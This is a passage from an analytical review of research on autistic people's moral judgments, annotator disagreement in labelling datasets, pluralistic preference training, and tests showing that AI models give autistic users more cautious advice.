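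Coelho and colleagues tried to settle the question with ten autobiographies by autistic writers. All ten described compassion and feelings for others that led directly to moral action. Seven described trouble applying a rule to new situations. Donna Williams, for example, received a serious lecture about writing graffiti on Parliament House, sincerely agreed never to do it again, and ten minutes later was writing different graffiti on a school wall. Coelho and colleagues argue that people with this trouble can't be acting from the kind of universal rules Kant had in mind, and they side with the sentimentalists.

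The autobiographies show that autistic people can care about others without consulting a rule. They are weaker evidence against Kennett, partly because the researchers picked books that discussed subjects such as empathy and rules. Eight of the ten writers were women, most were highly educated, and all were able to write a book. Williams's story also seems to show difficulty in seeing that two cases are alike, and a person can be fully committed to a principle but fail to notice that it applies.

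Greenberg and colleagues' data suggest that both sides may be partly right. Among 85 autistic participants who completed extra questionnaires, those with more affective empathy scored somewhat higher on Care, while those more interested in rule-based systems scored somewhat higher on Fairness. Each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

Neither side doubts that autistic people are moral agents, so the dispute is no reason to exclude them from decisions about how AI systems should behave. It may affect how a developer consults them, since someone who responds to a particular person's distress may have clear views about a specific case but little to say about a draft principle.

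### Who is missing, and what a diagnosis reveals

Almost all of this research concerns autistic people who speak and have no intellectual disability. Dempsey and colleagues excluded one child because of low intellectual ability, and Greenberg and colleagues note that their online volunteers may not represent autistic people with learning or intellectual disabilities. Forbes and colleagues point out that every study of autistic people's generosity to close and distant others took place in a rich country, with participants who could speak and had lower support needs. Psychologists therefore know least about the moral responses of autistic people who do not speak or who have an intellectual disability, the same people the social contract tradition finds hardest to include.

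None of these studies set out to examine ADHD or dyslexia. ADHD appears mainly as an additional diagnosis that complicates the results for autism. A company that cited this work as evidence of "neurodivergent values" would be applying findings about some autistic people to several much larger groups that nobody had tested.

The differences that hold up are differences in averages, and the groups overlap heavily. Autistic women scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on Fairness than other women. Assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread, a randomly chosen autistic woman would score higher than a randomly chosen non-autistic woman about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For generosity at distance 50, where the gap is unusually large, the figure is about 71%. An AI assistant that assumed an autistic user was more generous to near-strangers than a given non-autistic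 user would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Guessing from people's moral views whether they are autistic works even less well. Suppose that one woman in a hundred is autistic, and that a developer wants to recruit women who care unusually strongly about fairness, meaning those who score more than one standard deviation above the non-autistic average. About 26% of autistic women would qualify, compared with 16% of other women. But non-autistic women would make up about 98% of those who qualified, because there are so many more of them.

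## Experiments with labels, preference data and training

Developers train models on judgments of particular texts, such as whether a comment is abusive or which of two replies is better, rather than on moral questionnaires. People who answer a questionnaire similarly can still judge the same text differently. Researchers have tested what happens to uncommon judgments when developers collect labels, offer raters a choice of answers, and train on the results.

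### Which sentences insult autistic people

Developers use labelled examples to teach a system which remarks to block, so the people who label them decide what counts as an insult. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of this kind about autism, made up of 2,400 sentences from Reddit and neighbouring sentences for context. Nine undergraduate researchers volunteered as annotators, at least three of whom described themselves as neurodivergent. After a training session on the history of prejudice against autistic people, three annotators labelled each sentence as ableist (devaluing disabled people), not ableist, or needing more context.

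The training session used the example "At least I am not autistic", in which "at least" turns a statement of fact into an expression of relief. Many of the Reddit sentences were harder to judge. Some activists say that calling someone "high-functioning" ranks autistic people by their usefulness, but an autistic person asking for advice may use the term about themselves. Of 100 of the most disputed sentences, 48 contained medical language or stereotypes.

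Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters here because a majority of annotators labelled only about 10% of the sentences ableist. Two people who each picked a random 10% would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), mostly on sentences neither picked. If they agreed 86.5% of the time, their kappa would be 0.25. The AUTALIC annotators' average kappa was also 0.25, using a version for three or more people.

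The researchers then gave the sentences to four language models, whose average kappa with the human labels was only 0.09. All four had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result is weak evidence about today's best models, which are far more capable. Llama 3 flagged 42 sentences as ableist that every annotator had considered harmless, and 29 of these came from discussions within the autistic community. In one case, the writer described an organisation's view that being autistic is horrible, then rejected it in the next sentence. A moderation filter that made this mistake would delete autistic people's own conversations.

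Training on the labels raised the F1 score of BERT, an older and smaller language model, from 0.43 to 0.90. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of ableist sentences it finds. Rizvi and colleagues also report that the trained model wrongly flagged many harmless sentences, which is hard to reconcile with such a high score.

However, BERT was trained on majority labels, which hide much of the disagreement. The majority called 242 sentences ableist, but individual annotators used that label 1,023 times. Even if all three annotators had agreed on all 242 sentences, that would account for only 726 labels. At least 297 other sentences, more than the 242 that the dataset counts as ableist, must therefore have had one annotator who called them ableist and two who did not.

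Rizvi and colleagues published every individual label, so other researchers can recover these objections. To protect the annotators' privacy, they did not publish which of them were neurodivergent. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether neurodivergent annotators raised more of the objections, or train a system on those annotators' labels alone.

Another way to handle disagreement is to let annotators discuss their labels. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes six annotators who labelled anti-autistic language in four rounds and relabelled sentences as a group after each round. In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025) conclude that such discussion is likely to increase agreement, especially among the annotators who disagreed most. Dissenters may change their labels because they learn something or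 because they get tired of being the only one who disagrees. A higher kappa doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so a developer should also keep the labels from before the discussion.

### Giving some annotators more weight

*Annotator Positionality as Signal* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2026) tried giving some annotators' labels more weight. Each annotator took three tests. The first, the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, has 50 statements about traits such as noticing small sounds. The second measures stated attitudes, for example about whether autistic people should have children. The third, an implicit association test, measures how quickly people sort words when autism terms share a key with pleasant words, and when they share one with unpleasant words. Researchers interpret the difference in speed as a sign of bias that people may not admit or notice.

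The researchers rescaled the scores on each test to run from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning more autistic traits, more accepting attitudes or less implicit bias. They averaged the three into a trust score, R, and divided it by the average for the annotator's team to get a weight:

W = R / (team's average R).

A sentence then counts as ableist if the weighted average of its labels (1 for ableist, 0 for not) is above 0.5.

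This gives trusted annotators very little extra power. The weights in a team of three add up to 3, so one annotator would need a weight above 1.5 to outvote the other two. The highest weight was 1.168, or at most 39% of the vote. When three annotators each give a yes-or-no label, the weighted result is therefore the same as the majority's, even if one annotator disagrees.

The researchers nevertheless found that models agreed slightly less with the weighted labels than with ordinary majority labels. Across eight models, each tested with seven sets of instructions, kappa was 0.012 lower on average. Since a trusted annotator could not have overruled two colleagues, the drop must come from some other difference in how the two sets of labels were built. The models' ranking barely changed.

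Rizvi and colleagues conclude that majority voting underweights "autistic and autism-accepting perspectives". A critic could reply that their reasoning is circular, because they define trustworthy annotators partly by attitudes to autism and then treat those annotators' labels as the better standard. The lower kappa shows that models agree less with the weighted labels, but not that those labels are more accurate.

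The charge is fair for two of the three tests, which measure what people think or feel about autistic people. Weighting annotators by their scores on these tests selects them for their opinions, and whoever designs the test decides which opinions count. An autistic man who regards his own autism as an illness might lose influence because of that view. The other test measures autistic traits, which are a rough guide to who has experience of being autistic, and that experience is evidence about which remarks hurt.

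When the researchers used each test separately, the autism questionnaire made no detectable difference to the models' kappa. Weighting by stated acceptance raised kappa slightly, because the more accepting annotators called fewer sentences ableist. Weighting by the implicit association test, a reaction-time test that nine people took once each, lowered it. The paper's main result therefore depends heavily on the implicit association test.

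There is a better case for giving some annotators less weight. One annotator with a high bias score labelled 99.3% of sentences as something other than neutral, compared with 28% to 44% for the others, and did not agree with any of them much more often than chance would predict. Counting this person's labels in full would be unwise, but anyone who looked at the labels would have noticed the problem without testing the annotator's attitudes.

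A fairer test would ask autistic readers who had no part in the labelling which set of labels better matches their own reactions. The team's earlier study, *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025), came closer to this. Two autistic graduate students labelled randomly chosen sentences and discussed their disagreements, and the team kept the 283 sentences on which they fully agreed. This standard doesn't depend on attitude scores, but it leaves out the cases that divide autistic people. Such cases may be common, since the annotators with high autism scores in the 2026 study agreed little with one another (kappa = 0.21).

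Even a good set of labels may have little effect if the developer only puts examples in the model's instructions. In the 2026 study, average kappa was 0.155 with a definition and no examples. It fell to 0.103 with 283 examples labelled by annotators with high autism scores, and to 0.099 with examples from annotators with low scores. Telling the models to answer as an autistic person did not help either. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi and colleagues included 58 examples that described autism as a "deficit" or "illness" and that people had labelled anti-autistic, but the models still treated such language as harmless.

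### Choosing a jury

An earlier method lets the developer decide openly whose labels count. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues train a system to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example one that is half women. The system draws annotators who fit it from the dataset, predicts their labels and combines them. In a trial, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the system's classifications.

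Suppose, hypothetically, that 70% of autistic people and 20% of others would call a certain joke ableist. If 2% of annotators are autistic, about 21% of all annotators will object, and the joke will pass a majority vote. On a jury that is half autistic, the expected share of objections rises to 45%, which is still not a majority. For a majority to be expected to object, autistic people must make up more than 60% of the jury, or at least eight of twelve jurors.

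Mathematics can't determine whether eight is the right number, but the developer has to choose a number and can publish it, and critics can ask what would happen with four or twelve. Trust scores involve the same kind of decision, but it is hidden in three psychological tests and a formula. A jury can also represent experience directly, without anyone having to judge whether an autistic person's opinions are acceptable.

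The method needs many annotators who have said which groups they belong to. Nine people, three of them with high autism scores, would be too few to fill a varied jury. The system also predicts the jurors' verdicts, and it may learn to predict what autistic people think from only a handful of autistic annotators. A developer could check the predictions by asking some of the annotators to judge the same comments.

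### Answers that raters never see

Annotators who compare replies can only choose from what the developer shows them. Suppose an assistant writes four replies to an office worker who finds bars exhausting, and all four recommend going to the bar for an hour. An annotator who would rather recommend staying home must still pick one. The reward model then learns which kind of encouragement the annotator dislikes least, and the data do not record the annotator's objection to encouraging the worker to go.

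Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this problem is common for much larger groups. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose from four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers, two representing opposite values and one a balance between them. The fourth was a language model's ordinary reply.

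The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression, which stresses individual autonomy. Respondents in every country varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to judge where the answers fell. In English, nearly all favoured secular and self-expressive answers.

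The models' answers matched only 41% of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues' figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions, not the share of answers that people liked. The other 59% were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than every model tested. Some of this gap may be chance, because each person's scores came from only about 14 relevant requests, which makes them noisy and spreads them out.

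To collect preference data, developers usually have a model answer the same request several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues report that in 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four such answers contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. Their averages across models are similar or worse, with a traditional answer in only 15% of sets and a survival-oriented one in 30%. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help. A model can phrase the same advice in many ways without changing the values behind it.

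Their remedy is to have one model write all four answers together and instruct it to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction doesn't name any particular values, but it raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%.

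The researchers also tested whether deliberately varied candidate answers improved training. They took requests from PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and trained models to favour each of the four kinds of values. Models trained on ordinary candidate answers beat the originals about as often as expected by chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the training used deliberately varied answers from a single model, the trained models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

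GPT-4o, not people, chose the preferred answers in these tests and judged the trained models. This is a reasonable way to test whether the candidate answers limit what a model can learn, but it can't show that people with traditional values would like the resulting assistant.

Zhang and colleagues used the varied method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which can help a developer tell a careless answer from one based on experience. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, and the typical annotator had 26 conversations, so researchers can look for groups of annotators who repeatedly make similar choices.

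The method still depends on what kinds of answers the model produces when asked for diversity. Traditional values are common and well documented, so a model can write a traditional answer when prompted. It may be less able to write the answer an autistic person would want about drinks after work, particularly if the answers it produces differ mainly in religion and politics. A developer could invite autistic people to write some of the candidate answers, which would also add options the model had not generated.

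### What people ask for in their own words

Open questions avoid the problem of missing answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the 1,500 people in PRISM wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% mentioned it. Most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter of people.

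Among people who asked for truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. On a disputed medical question, an assistant that reported only the official advice might satisfy those who wanted expert opinion but annoy those who wanted unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about whether an assistant should seem human and how strict its safety rules should be.

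Many people made their requests conditional, separating what an assistant should do by default from what it should do when asked. A choice between two replies can't record that distinction. An annotator who picks the warmer reply may want warmth for everyone, or may like it but think others should be able to turn it off. The second position is often more useful to people with uncommon needs because it allows them a different setting.

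The answers averaged 40 words, so these percentages show which values came to mind first, not how many people support each one. Someone who didn't mention honesty presumably still doesn't want to be lied to. Classifying the answers also required judgment, and agreement between two people who independently coded a tenth of them had a kappa of 0.49. The study is better evidence that people use the same word for different wishes than of how common each wish is.

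### Steering a reward model towards one group

A developer who has preference data from a small group can use it to adjust a reward model trained on the general public's preferences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven countries in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Oh and colleagues named the groups in advance and trained a separate reward model for each, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues' max-min method looks for hidden groups and trains one assistant to serve the worst-off.

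They began with a general reward model and compared its predictions with each country's choices. Their first step, filtering, discards pairs of answers on which the general model already agrees with the country's raters. The remaining pairs should contain whatever is distinctive about the country. The second step gives each remaining pair a weight of

exp((score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer) / β),

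up to a maximum of 1. The scores come from the general model, and β controls how sharply the weight falls as disagreement grows.

In the draft report example, 72.5% of all choices went to the hedged answer and the rest went to the blunt one. With β at 1, each blunt choice would get a weight of 0.275/0.725, or 0.38. If 95% of choices had gone to the hedged answer, the weight would be only 0.05. The method therefore learns less from a group's disagreement with the majority the larger that majority is.

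Oh and colleagues give two reasons for this weighting. A choice that contradicts a strong consensus is more likely to be a mistake, and they want to avoid training a model on extreme opinions. These are sensible concerns about noisy data, but the weight depends on how confident the general model is, not on how much the choice matters to the person who made it. Like the removal of outlier reward models, the weighting also doesn't distinguish a cruel opinion from an unusual need.

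The researchers measured how often each reward model predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data. They also scored it separately on the disputed pairs, where the country's raters disagreed with the general model. These are the averages across the seven countries for the smaller of the two reward models they adjusted.

| Training on the country's data | Correct on all pairs | Correct on disputed pairs |
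|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, using all the data | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering and weighting, standard settings | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The best overall result was 1.3 percentage points better than ordinary training. Mexico gained 6.7 points with the standard settings, while South Africa lost 1.4. With a larger reward model, the full method did slightly worse than ordinary training on average, and weighting alone gained only 0.15 points. The method needs only about a third to a half of the pairs to reach these results.

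The last column of the table matters most to a minority. On disputed pairs, the best overall model sided with the general model against the country's own raters 71% of the time. The standard settings would serve people with distinctive preferences much better and lower overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. Oh and colleagues count high accuracy on disputed pairs as a possible sign of bias, so their choice of the best model partly reflects a view about how different a minority's model should be. They acknowledge that disagreeing with a reward model doesn't make a preference culturally authentic, and that countries contain minorities of their own.

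Gains can be larger when the model receives a description of the individual user. *DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turned the PRISM feedback into 23,763 questions, each with one answer that suited a particular user's stated preferences and one that did not. Training on these pairs raised the share of suitable answers from about 27% to between 78% and 89%.

This was an easier task than serving a moral minority. GPT-4o wrote the questions and both answers, so the answers differ more clearly than they would in real conversations. When people checked a sample, they picked the intended answer in 97% of the cases they could decide. The seven "values" also include fluency, creativity and helpfulness, which are mostly qualities a user might want in any answer. The study suggests that modest training can teach a model to follow a profile if someone knows what the profile should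 contain.

### Keeping answers varied

Ordinary training can nearly eliminate a minority's preferred answer, as in the draft report example. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace this to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version. The penalty pushes the model towards answers that the starting version was likely to write and also towards variety, and developers normally control both effects with a single number.

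Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each effect its own number. Let a be the weight on variety and b the weight on staying close to the starting model. If there are two possible answers and p(y) is the share of raters' choices that go to answer y, the ideal result of training is

π(y) is proportional to π_base(y)^(b/a) × p(y)^(1/a).

When a and b are equal, this is ordinary training. When a is 1, the raters' choices keep their original proportions, apart from the starting model's influence.

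Separating the numbers helps when the starting model is already biased. Suppose it gives the hedged answer 20 times as often as the blunt one, and raters choose the hedged answer 72.5% of the time. With ordinary training and both numbers at 1, the odds in favour of the hedged answer become about 53 to 1, so users get the blunt answer less than 2% of the time. If b is reduced to 0.1, the starting model matters much less and the odds fall to 3.6 to 1. Users then get the blunt answer about 22% of the time, close to the 27.5% of the time that raters chose it.

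Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and compared their method with the usual way of adding variety, choosing each word more randomly. Increasing the randomness soon produced gibberish. In two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, their method varied the doctor's name and family while keeping the text mostly readable. On the hardest school math problems, with 128 attempts at each, it beat ordinary training by 10%, because varied attempts were more likely to include one that worked.

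However, ordinary training did best on easy and medium problems, and answer quality fell as variety increased. Slocum and colleagues therefore recommend a setting between ordinary training and full proportionality. But a cautious setting may do little for a minority. With b at 0.1, a at 0.2 and a starting model that favours neither answer, the odds of a hedged answer would still be about 127 to 1.

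The loss of quality may be partly because some disagreement is error. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of Slocum and colleagues' datasets, and much of this is probably noise. Exaggerating the majority's preference removes many mistakes along with minority preferences, while a method that preserves variety keeps both. Repeated comparisons and written reasons, like those in Community Alignment, would help a developer decide which disagreements to keep.

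As with random dictatorship, varied answers don't ensure that each person gets an answer that suits them. The experiments measured the variety and quality of a model's answers, but not whether any group of raters got more of what it wanted.

None of these training experiments grouped raters by neurotype. Liang and colleagues' user profiles record age, gender, education, employment, English proficiency, birthplace and marital status, and Zhang and colleagues balanced parts of their dataset by age, gender and ethnicity. Sample size need not have prevented a comparison by neurotype. If one in a hundred of Community Alignment's annotators is autistic, the dataset includes about 36 autistic people, and Oh and colleagues included any country with more than 20 respondents. An optional question about neurodivergence would have let researchers compare neurodivergent annotators' choices with everyone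 else's and test whether a reward model trained on the whole dataset predicts both equally well.

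## Tests of how models treat autistic users, and interviews with developers

Researchers can test how a finished model treats autistic users without knowing anything about its training. They ask it the same question with and without a mention of autism, then compare the answers. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn and colleagues collected about 345,000 answers from six models this way. One of their questions is nearly the same as the office worker's. A user who feels drained after a long day asks whether to join colleagues for drinks.

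### Turning stereotypes into dilemmas

The researchers began with 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier studies, including some flattering ones, such as honesty and creativity. For each, they wrote a dilemma in the form "Should I do A or B?" Both options were reasonable, so the best choice depended on what the user was like. In the dilemma for poor social skills, the user asks whether to comfort a friend who is upset about a breakup or suggest a therapist. A model that assumes the user is socially clumsy should be more likely to recommend suggesting a therapist.

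Each of the six models then wrote 20 new versions of every dilemma. This gave 120 versions per stereotype and made the results less dependent on the researchers' own wording.

Before testing the effect of autism, the researchers checked that each set of dilemmas measured the stereotype it was meant to. They added a line in which the user claimed either the trait or its opposite, such as poor or good social skills, to see whether the advice changed. If a model gives shy and outgoing users the same advice, a different answer for autistic users can't show that it assumes they are shy. The advice changed significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of stereotype and model. The dilemmas about meanness did worst, with only two models responding to whether the user was mean or kind.

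The researchers then compared users who said they were autistic, in one of five wordings, with users who didn't mention it. Each model answered every dilemma ten times under each of four conditions: the trait, its opposite, autism and no description. This produced 345,600 answers (12 × 120 × 10 × 4 × 6).

### More cautious advice

Mentioning autism changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations. The changes were most consistent in four areas, where nearly all favoured the more cautious option. The table shows how often each model recommended that option, first without and then with a mention of autism. The percentages come from Wohn and colleagues' published counts.

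| Model | Decline a social invitation | Choose the familiar over the new | Stay home instead of dating | Avoid a confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% → 74% | 62% → 93% | 39% → 57% | 35% → 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% → 61% | 20% → 73% | 24% → 30% | 33% → 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% → 74% | 64% → 95% | 29% → 33% | 39% → 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% → 77% | 59% → 94% | 29% → 46% | 45% → 42% |
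| Llama 4 Scout | 40% → 84% | 24% → 79% | 49% → 69% | 32% → 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44% → 75% | 23% → 60% | 33% → 40% | 34% → 44% |

Across the six models, mentioning autism raised the share of answers that recommended declining an invitation from 35% to 74%. It made little difference in the dilemmas about honesty, meanness and low intelligence. Two of the changes in the table, Gemini's on dating and GPT-4o mini's on confrontation, could be due to chance.

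The researchers' measure divides each change by the larger of the two rates, so the result depends on which option they count. Gemini's recommendations of the familiar option rose from 64% to 95%, a gap of 0.33. Its recommendations of the new option fell from 36% to 5%, a gap of 0.86, although both figures describe the same answers. Plain percentages are a safer way to compare the models.

The invitation dilemmas all involved a tired user, so they don't show that the models would tell a well-rested autistic person to stay home. The models also had to choose A or B. In an ordinary conversation, an assistant could suggest going for an hour or ask what the user wanted from the evening. The researchers also did not test users who mentioned something else about themselves, such as migraines or a new baby. A model might treat any such remark as a hint that the user would like permission to decline,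 so some of the change in its advice could come from the user giving a reason at all rather than from the model's assumptions about autism.

### How much stereotypes explain

The models advised autistic users to decline in 74% of answers, compared with 55% for users who called themselves introverted, shy, timid, reserved or antisocial. This gap suggests that the models were not simply assuming that autistic people are introverted. Only Gemini treated the two groups alike.

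The confrontation results fit the stereotype even less. When users described themselves as dangerous or intimidating, three models became more likely to recommend confronting someone and one became less likely. When users said they were autistic, five models became less likely to recommend it. These models seem to have treated autistic users as people who needed protection, not as a threat.

Wohn and colleagues also checked whether autism and individual traits changed the advice most in the same dilemmas. The average correlation ranged from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek, so stereotypes explain only part of the pattern. The researchers suggest that the models may also treat autism as a medical problem, or tell autistic users what they supposedly want to hear. A general tendency toward caution would also fit the results, because declining, choosing the familiar, staying home and letting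 an insult go all reduce the risk of an unpleasant experience. If caution is the cause, teaching a model that many autistic people are sociable might not stop it from advising them to stay home.

### Affirming or infantilising

The researchers then interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. The interviewer was also autistic and told them so. Participants saw charts showing how mentioning autism had changed the models' choices, and pairs of full-length replies to the same request.

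Participants disagreed about the cautious advice. One appreciated it because they did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and thought such advice could do real damage. A third thought it made some sense in that case. One participant said of cautious advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some people found it helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

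An average of these verdicts would be useless to a developer. Suppose one person rates the advice 5 because it protects them from exhaustion, and another rates it 1 because it treats them like a child. The average is 3, an opinion neither of them holds. An assistant designed to match it might recommend an hour at the bar. The first person would still lose the evening of rest they needed, and the second would still be told that they couldn't manage a whole evening. As with the max-min rule applied to a divided group, the problem is treating autistic people as one group with one preference. A diagnosis doesn't reveal how tired the person is, how many invitations they have turned down lately or whether they want more friends, and good advice depends on all three.

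A model that ignored autism completely would show no difference in the experiment, but it would disappoint people who had mentioned their autism for a reason. Most participants said they would mention it when asking for relationship advice, and only one said they would not. Several liked the more specific, step-by-step replies that autistic users received.

Participants often judged the charts harshly, then softened when they read a model's explanation. One had expected condescension and instead found concern for the user's comfort. But a considerate explanation can accompany bad advice, and it may not describe what produced the answer. The charts also contain information that individual users lack, because someone who receives a kind reply recommending rest can't tell that the model gives most autistic users the same recommendation.

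Wohn and colleagues suggest showing users how often a model would recommend each option, or giving them a slider between comfort and challenge. They also propose training models to distinguish what users say about their identity from what they say they want. Participants' suggestions included asking the same question with and without mentioning autism, or describing relevant traits instead of giving the diagnosis. Most of these remedies require extra work from the user, who may be asking for advice because they don't know what they want.

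### Needs, labels and memory

Describing a need leaves the model less to infer than giving a diagnosis does. "Loud rooms exhaust me" is relevant to drinks in a bar but not to lunch in the park, whereas "I am autistic" could affect the advice on both. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults who used AI assistants and found that they generally described needs. A wheelchair user, for example, might ask for ideas for accessible dates. Participants tended to give a diagnosis only for medical questions or when they expected it to be useful to the assistant. Only one of the 12 identified as autistic or otherwise neurodivergent, so the study is weak evidence of what autistic people usually do.

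Assistants with memory can carry a disclosure into conversations where it isn't relevant. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user. About a third of the users had health-related information in memory. If an assistant with memory behaved like the models in the experiment, someone who mentioned autism once while asking about noise-cancelling headphones could get more cautious dating advice months later without knowing why.

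### A test of later models

The percentages from Wohn and colleagues describe six models that have since been replaced. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) tested two later models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It did not repeat the dilemmas about invitations and dates, so its results don't show whether later models still steer autistic users away from social events.

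One study examined masking, which means hiding autistic or other neurodivergent traits to seem neurotypical. It combined 24 requests with four user profiles: autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD. Some requests invited advice on masking. In one, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Each model answered without a profile, with a profile giving the user's neurotype and preferences, and with that profile plus explicit instructions, one of which forbade advice to mask. This produced 576 answers. Two AI judges scored how strongly each answer encouraged masking, from 0 to 4.

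| Model | No profile | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone changed the style of the answers, which had more headings and fewer words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Those words fell from about two per answer to fewer than one for every two answers. But the models encouraged masking about as much as before until they received explicit instructions. An autistic user could therefore get an answer that looked better suited to them but gave much the same advice about fitting in.

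The improvement in the last column mainly shows that the models follow instructions, because the instructions forbade exactly what the judges were scoring. The scores were also low to begin with, and no neurodivergent people rated the answers.

The scoring treats encouraging someone to mask as harmful. Gupta and Buryi cite research that links masking to psychological distress, which is a good reason not to recommend it unprompted. But a worker who fears losing their job may want practical tips for getting through meetings. Without a profile, both models gave such tips. With the instructions, both first rejected the idea that the user should try to act normal, then offered ways to work out what the boss meant. Some users would feel respected by this reply, but others would feel that the assistant had answered a more acceptable question than the one they asked.

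Tests can show how a model treats people, whether that treatment changes when they mention autism, and whether an instruction makes a difference, but they can't settle which reply is right. Whether an assistant should help someone mask when they ask for help is a question about values, and test designers have to take a position on it before they can call a score good or bad. The same is true of the advice about invitations. In the experiment, models told 35% of users who didn't mention autism to decline, but that figure is only a point of comparison and could be too low for everyone.

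### Writing in an autistic voice

A developer who can't find enough autistic raters may want to have a model play one. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write in an autistic voice. Ten models rewrote 2,120 Reddit sentences from the AUTALIC dataset, once as an autistic person talking to other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person talking to other neurotypical people.

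The neurotypical version served as a control. Any rewriting changes some words, so comparing only the original and the autistic version couldn't show whether the autistic voice had caused the changes. If the autistic version differs more from the original than the neurotypical version does, something about the persona must be responsible.

The researchers discarded the output of three models that were unsuitable for the task or often failed at it, which left 13,274 usable pairs from seven models. On a scale from 0 to 1, wording overlap with the originals was 0.019 higher for the neurotypical versions than for the autistic versions. The two versions preserved the meaning equally well. With so many pairs, even a very small difference is statistically significant, and few readers would notice this one.

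The control also can't correct for sentences that suit one speaker better than the other, such as the Reddit sentences that insult autistic people. A model may have to change more words to turn a complaint about an annoying autistic colleague into something an autistic person would tell autistic friends, and those extra changes would suggest that it understood the task.

Rizvi and colleagues argue that the failures they found by reading the rewrites are more revealing. Mistral NeMo often left the autistic version blank after the heading "Rewritten Sentence:", although it could write the neurotypical version. Dolphin Mistral invented content based on stereotypes of each audience. Gemma 3 and one of the DeepSeek models described the task instead of doing it. The prompt also told the models to save their work in an Excel file, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have caused some of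 the irrelevant text.

They blame alignment training, such as RLHF. The experiment can't establish this, because it compared different models instead of the same model before and after that training. The models were also small, with at most 20 billion parameters. The study is a good reason not to use small models as substitutes for autistic writers, but it doesn't show how well the leading models would do.

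The researchers also compared models' judgments with those of two autistic adults. The two independently labelled 100 sentences as anti-autistic or not, and disagreed on 52. The researchers kept those 52 and asked the annotators to discuss 15 of them and explain their reasoning. The two annotators still disagreed on three of the 15.

In several cases, the annotators knew something that the models missed. One writer asked whether "autism speak" used to be good. The annotators recognised a sincere question about Autism Speaks, an American charity with many autistic critics, but most of the models labelled the sentence anti-autistic, and one interpreted it as being about how autistic people talk. Another model flagged an affectionate story about a mother who kept denying that the writer was autistic. When a sentence was ambiguous, the annotators sometimes declined to choose a label, while most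 models confidently labelled it anti-autistic.

These are useful examples of what an autistic reader may notice, but 15 sentences chosen from a set of disagreements can't show how often models go wrong. They also don't provide a single autistic standard to compare the models with. If the researchers had recruited only one of the two annotators, a model could have scored quite differently.

### What developers had considered

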